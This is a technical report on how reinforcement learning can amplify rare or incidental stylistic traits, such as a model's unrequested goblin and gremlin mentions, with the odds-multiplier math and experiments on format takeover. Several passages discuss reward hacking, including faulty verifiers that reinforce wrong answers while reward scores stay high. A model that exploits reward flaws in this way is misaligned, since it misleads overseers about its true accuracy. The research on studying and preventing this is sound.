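# Whether reinforcement learning can turn developers' incidental style into prominent model behaviour

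## What is being asked, and how reward training works

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, sometimes pick up habits of style that nobody asked for. In April 2026, OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, included a standing instruction to the new GPT-5.5 model not to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (quoted on the programmer Willison's blog, 2026). The ban appeared twice in instructions more than 3,500 words long, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's New AI Models Ordered To Never Talk About 'Goblins, Gremlins'* (2026).

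OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward that the company meant to encourage a playful personality but that also happened to favour mentions of creatures. The more general question is whether reinforcement learning can take a stylistic trait that is rare in the text a model learned from, or peculiar to the people who built the model, and make it common.

### From raw text to an assistant

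Developers build an assistant in stages. In pretraining, they train the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages, shows a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 completing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, a model that has been through the later stages, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

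The change begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate examples of good responses token by token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, using a method that developers of later assistants adopted. About 40 contractors wrote the examples, for some 13,000 prompts. Another model can also write the examples, and its habits can then pass to the model being trained.

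In reinforcement learning (RL), the model (called the policy) learns from its own responses (called rollouts) instead of from examples. A reward scores each rollout, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Imitation, when it works, reproduces a habit about as often as it appears in the examples. RL has no such target frequency, so a kind of response becomes more likely for as long as it scores higher than the alternatives.

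Take an invented case. A user writes, "My loop should print ten lines and prints eleven. Why?" The policy writes four rollouts.

| Rollout | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Names the error and gives the corrected line | 2 | +1 |
| Does the same, and calls the error "a gremlin in your loop condition" | 3 | +2 |
| Names the error but gives no correction | 1 | 0 |
| Blames the print function, wrongly | −2 | −3 |

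The mean score of the group is 1, and the advantage of a rollout is its score minus that mean. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, write it, for a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, as

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} r_g.$$

(The original version of this method also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.) The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. So the two complete answers become more likely, the wrong one becomes less likely, and the third isn't directly pushed either way.

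The advantage applies to the response as a whole, so the update makes both the correction, which deserved the +2, and the incidental gremlin more likely. The update from one group changes very little, and if gremlins also appear in bad answers elsewhere, the upward and downward pushes roughly cancel. They stop cancelling when the reward has an uplift for the trait, meaning that it scores responses with the trait higher than responses to the same prompt without it. In the example, the uplift for the gremlin is a full point.

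A small bias of this kind can influence training many times. Even the modest research run by Baldo and colleagues had 200 steps of 512 rollouts each, or about 100,000 scored responses. Commercial runs have grown a great deal. Lambert puts post-training (everything after pretraining) at about 5% of the computation behind DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, whereas Baldo and colleagues report that some developers now use at least as much computation for RL as for pretraining.

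### Where the score comes from

For most questions of style, no program can compute the right score, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer. In the InstructGPT recipe, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Developers build the reward model by replacing the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number.

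The usual way to get from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength and that the chance of one beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r$,

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

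If two responses have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to pick either. The gremlin answer scores one point higher than the plain one, so a rater would pick it about 73% of the time; with a three-point lead, the figure would be about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the pairs, which falls as the chosen responses' scores rise relative to the rejected ones'.

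Each pair records which response the rater chose, but not why. A rater may have preferred the gremlin answer because it was friendly or clear, or may have chosen almost at random (Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time). Any feature that recurs in the preferred responses can come to raise the score, whatever the raters' reasons. In an early example, InstructGPT was asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, and it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Its developers suspected that this was partly because they had told the contractors to reward epistemic humility, so the contractors tended to favour answers that hedged and the reward model learned to score such answers higher. They did not test this explanation, but each step is plausible.

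With a verifiable reward, a program checks the result. Suppose it runs the corrected loop and counts the lines. The first two rollouts in the table now get 1 and the other two get 0, for advantages of +0.5 and −0.5, so the response with the gremlin scores no higher than the plain correction. Training on this one group still reinforces the gremlin along with the correct code, but over many groups that effect averages out unless gremlins appear with working code more often than chance would predict. A rubric reward falls between these two types. A language model checks each response against a written list of criteria, and developers use it for tasks that no program can mark, such as counselling or fiction.

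Most recipes also include a KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the policy drifts away from a reference model, usually the SFT model it started from. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* gives the common form, which subtracts $\beta\,(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ from the reward, where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. A response that is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model loses about $0.69\beta$ points. Whether that is enough to suppress a trait depends on $\beta$ and on how much the trait raises the reward.

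### What makes a trait incidental

An incidental trait is a feature of style (a word, an opening, a format, a kind of joke) that the task does not call for and that nobody set out to train, such as calling a bug a gremlin. It differs from a requested style, which a user or developer wanted, and from a capability, which is success at the task itself. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) describes how RL taught an earlier Codex model to write code that closely mirrors human style, which is a requested style, and to keep running tests until they passed, which is a capability.

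The line between requested and incidental style is not always sharp. OpenAI asked for playfulness, and mentioning goblins is one way of being playful, but it did not ask for goblins, and a model could have been playful in many other ways. An incidental trait is not necessarily bad, but it becomes a tic when it recurs and users start to notice it. Baldo and colleagues point out that starting one reply with "Okay" is harmless, but starting most replies that way is a problem. In one of their runs, the share of such replies rose from almost none to about 60%.

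### Three claims that are easy to run together

Anyone who says that RL turned the developers' quirks into the model's personality is making three claims, and each could be true without the others.

Amplification means that reward training raised a trait above its base rate, the share of responses that showed it before that training began. The best evidence would be two runs from the same starting model on the same prompts, one with the ordinary reward and one with a reward that doesn't favour the trait. If the trait becomes more common only under the ordinary reward, that reward caused the increase. If it becomes more common in both runs, or the SFT model already showed it just as often, something else explains its frequency. A jump between two public releases is much weaker evidence, because a company may change its data, prompts and rewards at once.

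Spread is the claim that the trait then appears where no reward ever favoured it, whether under other prompts, in parts of the output that the reward does not score, or in later models. Evidence for spread would be an increase in the trait in those places as training continues elsewhere. If the trait disappears outside the setting where it was rewarded, that counts against spread. So does finding that another reward favoured it in the new setting, since that would be a second case of amplification. There are at least two routes to distinguish. The policy may generalise during RL, or developers may reuse its rollouts as SFT examples, from which the next model copies the habit.

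Developer origin is the hardest claim to define because it has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, the developers write or joke in a certain way more than other people do, and the model picked up the habit from them. A measured match between staff writing and model output would support this reading, and an experiment in which changing the author changes the trait would support it more strongly. Evidence that the trait came from pretraining text or from the taste of hired raters counts against it, as does finding the same trait in models from companies whose staff have little in common. On the weak reading, the developers only made some choice, such as the wording of a prompt, that happened to favour a trait they never had. This reading is much less interesting because it is nearly always true of some trait in a model.

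*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) argues that raters, who come disproportionately from technical and educated groups, favour prose that looks precise and well organised, and that RL will multiply em dashes if raters see them as a sign of such prose. This is an untested conjecture. If it is right, RL has amplified a style, but the taste behind it was the raters' rather than the developers'.

### Where developers' taste can enter

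Developers rarely write a model's responses themselves, but they make choices at almost every stage, and at least six of those choices can pass their taste on to the model.

- Selected text: *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that assistants absorb traits from the human characters they resemble in training stories, so whoever picks the stories picks some of the traits.
- Persona prompts: the text that told ChatGPT to be "Nerdy" asked it to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", which is somebody's idea of what a nerd sounds like.
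- Written rubrics: a rubric rewards only what its authors thought of, or what someone prompted them to write down, as Baldo and colleagues observe.
- Rater instructions: Ouyang and colleagues wrote the guide that their contractors followed and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and they concluded that they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences.
- The choice of judge: the same team picked its contractors partly by how well they agreed with the researchers on a labelling task, and a developer who appoints a language model as judge takes on that model's leanings too.
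- Staff testing: OpenAI employees noticed the goblins while trying out GPT-5.5 in Codex, and a habit that testers find charming presumably has a better chance of release than one that annoys them.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Mathematics can show what must happen to a trait given its base rate, its uplift and the KL penalty, but not whether real rewards have such uplifts. Controlled experiments can show this, and they are the best evidence of cause, though strictly only for the model, reward and length of training tested. The goblin case adds evidence from a commercial product with real users, but OpenAI ran that investigation on its own data, and outsiders cannot repeat it.

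The most informative experiments on spread are those that reward a trait in one setting and look for it in others. Reports on other deployed systems help to show whether the goblins were an isolated case, but outsiders who see a model's style drift usually cannot see the reward behind it. To study origin, researchers can compare a model's style with that of its developers, its raters and its pretraining text. A match narrows the possible sources but does not show how the style got into the model.

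## How reward can make a rare trait common, in theory

Suppose that one answer in a thousand mentions gremlins, and that mentioning them slightly raises the reward of an otherwise identical answer. How common gremlins can become depends mostly on the ratio of that extra reward to β, the weight of the KL penalty. At a ratio of 3, they reach about 2% of answers, and at a ratio of 7, just over half. Both figures assume that training runs long enough to reach its optimum, and that the model mentions gremlins often enough during training for the reward to reinforce them.

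### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a given prompt, the objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The sums run over all possible responses $y$, and the second sum is the average charge for drifting away from the reference model. To find the best policy, imagine moving a sliver of probability from one response to another. If the second response has the higher reward after its charge, the move raises the total. At the best policy no such move helps, so reward minus charge must be the same number $c$ for every response:

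$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

$Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Differentiating the penalty also produces an extra β, but it is the same for every response, so it makes no difference.) *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation and describes the result as an exponential tilt of the original policy. The formula was standard in RL before anyone applied it to language models, as Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) note in *Wrong the Same Way*.

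Now sort the responses into those with the trait and those without. Let $p$ be the base rate, so that the odds of the trait are $p/(1-p)$. Let the reward be a score $q$ for everything else about the response, plus a constant uplift Δ if the trait is present. The key assumption is that the trait is otherwise unrelated to the reward, meaning that under the reference model $q$ has the same distribution with gremlins as without them. Adding up the formula over each set gives $p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}M/Z$ for responses with the trait and $(1-p)M/Z$ for the rest, where $M$ is the average of $e^{q/\beta}$ in either set. Dividing the one by the other leaves

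$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=e^{\Delta/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Training to the optimum therefore multiplies the odds of the trait by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$.

If answers with gremlins are also wrong more often, $M$ is smaller for them and the multiplier shrinks. An uneven uplift makes the multiplier larger. Suppose half of the gremlin jokes get an uplift of 6β and the other half get none, for an average of 3β. The multiplier is then the average of $e^6$ and 1, which is about 202, whereas a constant uplift of 3β gives only about 20. From a base rate of 0.1%, the uneven uplift puts gremlins in about 17% of answers and the constant one in about 2%. Nearly all the gremlins in the 17% come from the half that gets the uplift.

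### From one answer in a thousand

The table applies the odds formula to a trait with a base rate of 0.1%. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real model.

| Uplift divided by β | Multiplier on the odds | Share of responses at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.45% |
| 3 | 20 | 2% |
| 4.5 | 90 | 8% |
| 6 | 403 | 29% |
| 7 | 1,097 | 52% |

The effect of a given uplift depends heavily on β. The gremlin in the earlier example added one point of reward, which would raise its share of answers from 0.1% to 0.27% with β = 1, and to about 96% with β = 0.1.

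A penalty on drift can still allow a trait to become 500 times as common, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the change. In the last row, a gremlin response is 523 times as likely as under the reference model, but its penalty is only 6.26β. Subtracting that from the uplift of 7β leaves a net gain of 0.74β. Plain responses have become about half as likely as before, so their penalty is negative, which gives them the same net gain of 0.74β.

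For the same reason, a trait's rarity does little to stop it from becoming common at the optimum. Each tenfold drop in the base rate adds only 2.3 to the ratio needed to reach a given share, so a trait that starts in one in a million responses needs a ratio of about 14 to reach half of them. The formula also applies to each prompt separately. With a ratio of 3, gremlins would rise from 1% to 17% of responses on one prompt, but only from 0.01% to 0.2% on another. Users would probably first notice the tic on the kinds of prompts where it was already most common.

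A company rarely trains a model only once. Suppose it does four training runs, each with a ratio of 1.5, and each run uses the previous model as both its starting point and its reference. The exponents add up, so the trait follows the first four rows of the table, reaching about 0.45%, 2%, 8% and 29% after successive runs. No single run looks alarming, but the penalty does not count earlier drift because it measures drift only from the latest reference model. If the company had kept the original SFT model as the reference throughout, the trait would have stayed at 0.45% however many runs it did. This illustration assumes that the uplift stays the same, that every run reaches its optimum and that nobody filters out the trait between runs.

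When training uses no KL penalty, the strength of the effect depends on the length of the run. If an idealised update multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\eta r}$ at every step and then rescales, the odds of the trait grow by a factor of $e^{\eta t\Delta}$ after $t$ steps, so $\eta t$ plays the role of 1/β. In a check by Li and colleagues, 400 steps with η = 0.05 led to the same policy as the optimum for β = 0.05, as expected, because 400 × 0.05 and 1/0.05 both equal 20. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly under idealised training. A favoured trait's share of responses therefore keeps climbing towards 100% until somebody stops the run, whereas with a penalty it would settle at some share.

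### Why the penalty does not keep responses varied

The exponential formula is also relevant to the broader worry that RL makes a model's responses less varied. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens because the objective itself often has a narrow optimum, not because optimisation fails. Linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. When β is as low as 0.001, as in one of their examples, a single solution gets nearly all the probability. At that setting, an uplift of 0.007 would raise gremlins from 0.1% to 52%.

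Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a related result about strategies, meaning groups of responses that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. For any share above zero, however small, there is a finite ratio of reward gap to β beyond which all the alternatives to the best strategy together keep no more than that share. Replacing the KL divergence with another common measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, does not prevent this. In their experiments, accuracy dropped abruptly late in training for two families of models under five training recipes, including two with a divergence penalty, and they attribute the drop to concentration on one strategy. These experiments concern ways of solving problems, so they are only indirect evidence about style.

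A model may also be unable to represent the varied policy that the formula prescribes. In that case, when β is small, a policy that repeats one valid answer may outperform a more varied policy that sometimes makes mistakes (Dymetman, 2026, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*). Lowering β further leaves fewer distinct answers. This prediction is qualitative, and how strongly it applies depends on the model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* similarly attributes the pressure to collapse to maximising expected reward. The KL penalty only opposes that pressure, so the balance depends on how carefully developers choose β.

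Real training does not follow these formulas exactly. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters to play chess, where one can estimate the probability of every legal move before and after RL. They tested whether RL only sharpened the SFT policy, by raising all its probabilities to one common power. The fit was moderate, and the best power varied a lot between positions. On hard puzzles, RL lifted some correct moves from below 5% into the model's top three, which shows that a rare but rewarded choice can become common. On other hard puzzles, RL strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred, which the odds formula does not explain, since the wrong move earned no reward.

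### What the policy never writes

A reward cannot raise a trait that never appears in the rollouts. If gremlins appear in 0.1% of responses, a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one with probability

$$1-0.999^{16}\approx 1.6\%.$$

The uplift has no effect in the other 98.4% of groups. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, describe a probability threshold of about 1/K, where K is the group size. A response whose probability is far below this threshold gets almost no reinforcement of its own, and it becomes less likely as the responses that are sampled become more likely.

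For a trait that could appear under any prompt, the number of rollouts in the whole run matters more than the number in one group. A run of about 100,000 rollouts, such as the one by Baldo and colleagues, would contain about a hundred gremlins if their rate stayed at 0.1%. At a rate of one in 100,000, it would contain about one, which would give the model very little to learn from.

Even when a rare trait does appear, it grows slowly at first. Lochab and colleagues show that under plain gradient steps, the expected push on a response is proportional to its current probability. A trait at 0.1% therefore takes roughly ten times as long to double as a trait at 1%, and a run may well end long before the trait reaches the share in the table. The odds formula is thus a better guide to a reward's eventual effect than to the result of a particular run.

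Base rates this low are easy to find in a real model. For *PosteriorBench* (2026), Xun, Johnson and colleagues sampled 50 million short responses to each of 20 user prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. They searched the responses for seven features, such as a swear word or a Chinese character. Of the 140 combinations of prompt and feature, 108 had rates between about one in 100,000 and one in ten, and the other 32 were rarer. The researchers then compared ways of making the model produce a feature at least 10% of the time while keeping the responses otherwise typical. Methods that trained on sampled examples of the feature usually fell short of 10% when given little computation. Most of the poor results came from the rarest features, for which the methods found few examples to learn from. Ordinary reward training differs from these methods but faces the same shortage of examples.

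Supervised training can introduce behaviour that a model would not otherwise produce for RL to reinforce. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, gave three small language models synthetic tasks that required them to combine simple skills. Some versions of the models had mastered every separate skill but still failed to improve under RL, because they never produced a complete solution for the reward to reinforce. After supervised training on a modest number of complete solutions, RL brought large gains. If styles behave in the same way, a few gremlins in the SFT examples could have a large effect by making the trait common enough for RL to reinforce.

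### When the other scores tie

The odds formula uses the raw reward, but some training methods rescale it first. The original version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the group method in the gremlin example, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose 16 rollouts all answer an easy question correctly and one of them mentions a gremlin. The fifteen plain answers score 1 and the gremlin answer scores 1.01. The gremlin answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, and each of the others gets about −0.26. If the gremlin answer had scored 2, its advantage would still be about 3.9, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap in scores. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the gremlin answer's advantage would be about 0.009 with a score of 1.01 and 0.94 with a score of 2.

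The effect depends on the answers otherwise having equal scores. If half of the group had answered wrongly and scored 0, the gremlin answer with its extra 0.01 would get an advantage of 1.02, compared with 1.00 for the other correct answers. Verifiable rewards make exact ties common, since every correct answer gets the same score. If a developer adds a small bonus for friendliness to such a reward, the advantages could depend only on that bonus on easy prompts, where the whole group is correct.

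### A trait with no uplift

If the uplift is zero, the multiplier is $e^0 = 1$ and the trait keeps its share of responses whatever the value of β. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves a version of this for training that has converged under a KL penalty: options tied for the highest reward keep their initial proportions relative to one another. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that weakening the penalty doesn't make the rarer of these options more common relative to the others.

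Under plain gradient steps a rare trait fares worse. In the simplest case, with one prompt and a separate adjustable parameter for each response, two responses that both earn the full reward of 1 drift apart at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}=(\pi_1-\pi_2)(1-V),$$

where $V$ is the policy's pass rate, the share of its responses that earn the reward. Li and colleagues derive this equation, and Lochab and colleagues prove a similar result for GRPO. The more common response turns up in more rollouts and so collects more of the reinforcement, which makes it more common still. The drift slows down as the pass rate approaches 100%, because by then there is little left to reinforce.

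Suppose a policy has one common correct response, one rare correct response and one wrong response. At the start, half of its responses are correct, and the rare one makes up 0.1% of those. The equation implies that by the time the pass rate reaches 99%, the rare response makes up only about 0.01% of the correct ones, even though the reward never scored it below the common one.

So, judging by rarity alone, a rare trait should disappear, and a theory of how tics arise has to explain why some don't. Some may survive by luck. When Lochab and colleagues started a toy policy with equal probabilities on its correct outputs, training amplified whichever one happened to appear more often in the early samples, until it crowded out the others. But those outputs started equal, and a trait that starts at 0.1% would need a long run of luck. Qu cites experiments in which RL concentrated models on patterns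 already established in pretraining, which fits the expectation that training usually favours common habits.

Developers can also favour rare responses on purpose. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good responses that the reference model rarely writes. By the formula for the best policy, a rare response becomes as likely as a common one when its extra reward equals β times the log of the ratio of their reference probabilities. If the reference model writes the rare response 999 times less often, the extra reward needed is 6.9β. Lochab and colleagues instead add a penalty that evens out the probabilities of correct responses. Both methods are meant to preserve different ways of solving a problem, but they might also make a rare turn of phrase in a good answer more common.

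### How training on one prompt affects others

The results so far mostly treat each prompt on its own. A language model uses the same weights for all of them, so an update on one prompt also changes its responses to others. Huang and colleagues express the basic effect in one line. If training reinforces response $j$ with advantage $A_j$ and learning rate η, the log-probability of response $i$ changes by about

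$$\eta\,A_j\,K_{ij},$$

where $K_{ij}$ is positive if making either response more likely requires similar changes to the weights. They compared correct solutions to mathematics problems and found that pairs using the same method had much more positive values than pairs using different methods.

Li and colleagues studied what this does across prompts, in an experiment small enough for them to compute every probability exactly. The task was to multiply two numbers between 2 and 9, which gives 64 prompts, with the 100 strings from 00 to 99 as possible answers. The policy was a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, and supervised training had made it reliable on some prompts and almost useless on others. For RL, they used a deliberately faulty verifier that accepted one particular wrong answer on each prompt as well as the correct one. The accepted wrong answers ranged from a different one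 for each prompt to the same one for all 64, with the same number of faults at both extremes.

Before RL, an average of 12.8% of the answers the verifier accepted for each prompt were wrong. After 400 steps, this share averaged 2.5% over ten random seeds when each prompt had its own wrong answer and 16.0% when all prompts shared one.

To see how this can happen, suppose that the policy sometimes answers 37 whatever the question. (No product in the task equals 37.) If the verifier accepts 37 only for 7 × 8, training on that prompt makes 37 more likely. On the other 63 prompts 37 earns nothing, so its score falls below the average and training makes it less likely. All of these updates act on the same weights, and the 63 can outweigh the one. If every prompt accepts 37, they all push it up together. Under simplifying assumptions, the part of the change that comes from this shared answer is

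$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(h\mid x)=\frac{W}{N}\,\big(u_{\text{eff}}-\bar V\big).$$

Here $h$ is the wrong answer, $N$ is the number of prompts and $W$ is a weight that grows with how often the policy writes $h$. The effective share $u_{\text{eff}}$ is the fraction of that weight on prompts where $h$ is accepted, and $\bar V$ is the pass rate. The wrong answer becomes more common if $u_{\text{eff}}$ exceeds $\bar V$. Since the pass rate rises during training, a wrong answer can become more common at first and less common later. The equation leaves out other effects that turned out to be about as large, so it is only a guide to whether the answer will become more or less common.

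A control experiment supports the explanation. When each prompt had its own parameters, so that nothing could pass between prompts, the number of prompts sharing a wrong answer had almost no effect. Each doubling of that number changed the final share by about 0.003, compared with 0.018 for the ordinary shared model. The effect was again almost absent when each prompt had its own complete copy of the transformer, which rules out the different form of the model as the cause.

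Whether sharing amplifies a wrong answer depends on the learning rate. In the main comparison, the ten runs behind the average of 0.160 ended between 0.02 and 0.56, with a median of 0.11. That median is below the starting value, so at that learning rate it is safer to say that sharing removed the suppression. With a learning rate three times as high, the wrong answer's share rose by 0.6 on average and increased in all ten runs, while wrong answers specific to one prompt still became rarer. At the two highest learning rates, even those became more common, and accuracy collapsed. At every learning rate for which training converged, the wrong answer ended up more common when more prompts accepted it.

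A tic that fits almost any prompt resembles the wrong answer accepted on all 64 prompts. An explanation of a bug, a recipe and a summary of a contract share little content, but each could mention a gremlin. If the reward favours gremlins on most prompts, the updates should all strengthen the same tendency, whereas the content of good answers differs from prompt to prompt. The experiment gives a hint of this difference. On a scale where 1 means that two prompts call for the same change to the weights, the universal wrong answer scored 0.29 on average and the correct answers 0.03. Extending this result from wrong numbers to turns of phrase is an inference, because Li and colleagues used a tiny model with two-digit answers and planted the wrong answers through supervised training.

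A stylistic trait may spread even more easily than an error. A verifier that rejects 37 pushes that answer down, but on prompts where reward doesn't depend on gremlins, training pushes them neither up nor down on average. The same algebra suggests that a trait that raises reward on some prompts and doesn't affect it on the rest would not be pushed down on any prompt, and might spread beyond the rewarded setting, including to prompts with a different persona prompt. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens in a real model.

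If this is right, developers trying to prevent tics should look first for small biases that a reward has across all prompts. Li and colleagues tested the equivalent choice for verifiers, starting from a model that had learned one wrong answer shared by all prompts and another specific to each prompt. They stopped the verifier from accepting the shared answer in one test and the 64 separate ones in another. Both changes removed the same number of faults, but the first left the model's true accuracy 8 percentage points higher than the second, and 38 points higher at the larger learning rate. The verifier's scores stayed above 0.97 in every case, so a developer who watched only the reward would have seen almost nothing wrong.

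## Controlled experiments on which styles take over

Even when the reward depends only on the final answer, one style usually replaces the others, most often because some styles are more likely to lead to the right answer. When a reward model gives the score, a style can take over without that advantage, and the results can be much odder. In one experiment, almost every story a model wrote came to contain the word "galactic".

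### How one format drives out the others

To measure what RL does to a mixture of styles, researchers need to know what was in the mixture, and few developers publish their training data. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, therefore pretrained their own models from scratch, with either 150 million or 1 billion parameters. They used mathematical documents and up to three collections of maths problems with worked solutions:

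- TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems, with solutions that GPT-3.5 wrote as short Python programs.
- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million problems. Another language model, Mixtral, wrote the solutions, also as code.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million problems, with solutions in ordinary prose from a large Llama model.

Each collection has its own tags and layout, so the researchers could tell which one an answer imitated.

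They then ran RL on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths word problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Most runs used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older relative of GRPO. Before the end of the first epoch (one pass through the training problems), a 150M model that had seen all three collections was writing only TinyGSM-style programs. Its accuracy also rose fastest in that period. But it lost some variety, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell slightly towards the end of training.

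The format that is most common before RL does not always take over. One 150M model was pretrained on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1. Before RL, it wrote 62% of its answers in the style of OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% in the style of TinyGSM, but TinyGSM took over within an epoch. Another model, pretrained with eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 instead of four, started RL with similar shares. Its TinyGSM answers were more accurate, but OpenMathInstruct1 took over. Overall accuracy dropped as this happened, and the model ended up worse than the first. In most runs, though, the format that took over was the one that had been most accurate after pretraining.

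The format that took over also depended on the size of the model. A 1B model with all three collections in its pretraining data shifted to prose, although prose had been its rarest format and the TinyGSM format was more accurate at the start. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model could better learn to answer correctly in prose, while the smaller one relied on simple code.

These takeovers go further than they would at the exact optimum for a reward of 0 or 1. At that optimum, all the correct answers to a prompt keep their original proportions, so a format's final share depends on its starting share times its accuracy. If TinyGSM answers had been right twice as often as competing answers, shares of 28% and 62% would have become roughly equal. The takeovers probably go further because a small model can control its format much better than its correctness. The format then acts like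 a trait whose uplift is its lead in accuracy. With β at 0.001, the usual setting in these runs, a lead of one percentage point would multiply the odds of the format by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, but by only 2.7 if β were 0.01.

This explanation is an inference from the theory, but it fits what happened when the researchers raised the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01. TinyGSM still dominated, but the stronger penalty preserved some prose answers. Single-attempt accuracy ended up about the same, and the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts no longer fell.

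Formats that differ in accuracy are not incidental traits, because they affect success at the task. The study's closest example of an incidental trait comes from a 150M model trained only on TinyGSM. TinyGSM programs have a docstring, a note in quotation marks that describes what a function does. Python accepts single or double quotation marks, so the choice doesn't affect whether the answer is right. The model used both kinds before RL and settled on one during RL. It also became more consistent in copying the question into the docstring. The kind of mark it settled on may have been more common in better programs, or the more common kind may have replaced the other through the drift that affects traits with no uplift. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

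The result depended on the training algorithm too. GRPO also led to one dominant format, though accuracy often collapsed briefly during training. In expert iteration, the researchers generated 64 answers to each problem, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned the original model on them. Even after several rounds, this produced only a mild shift towards one format, probably because each round restarted from the original model.

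### Useful styles and their passengers

All the prompts in *Echo Chamber*'s RL stage were of one general type, so a single format could suit them all. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) gave a model two types of problem that required different methods. In an evaluation problem, the model started from a known number and applied a series of arithmetic steps. In an inversion problem, it received the result and had to find the starting number. Scrambled symbols stood for the numbers so that the model could not use arithmetic it already knew.

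The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on worked solutions in two styles. Forward solutions follow the steps in order, which suits evaluation, and backward solutions undo them from the end, which suits inversion. One version was trained on both styles, assigned at random. Its accuracy on problems with six to nine steps rose from 47% to 96% after RL. The accuracy of a version trained only on forward solutions went from 57% to 58%.

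Most of the mixed model's improvement came from matching the style to the problem, which it learned to do within about 40 steps. When 90% of the RL problems were evaluation problems, the share of forward solutions rose from about half to about 90% because the model had learned when to use each style. Looking only at the total, a reader could mistake this for a strong general preference for forward reasoning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that amplification can be a visible effect of selecting useful strategies, and suggest that this may explain why reasoning models so often backtrack and check themselves.

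This gives a practical test for a suspected tic. If gremlins had become common only in answers where they helped, such as when users had asked for a playful tone, selection would explain the rise. A rise in prompts where they don't help would need another explanation, such as a reward that favours them everywhere.

A trait can also rise because it happens to accompany success. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, work out how GRPO treats any feature that a rollout either has or lacks. Take a group of $G$ rollouts of which $n$ are correct, and suppose that $k^+$ of the correct ones and $k^-$ of the wrong ones have the feature. Adding up the advantages of the rollouts with the feature, each divided by the group's standard deviation, gives

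$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}\right).$$

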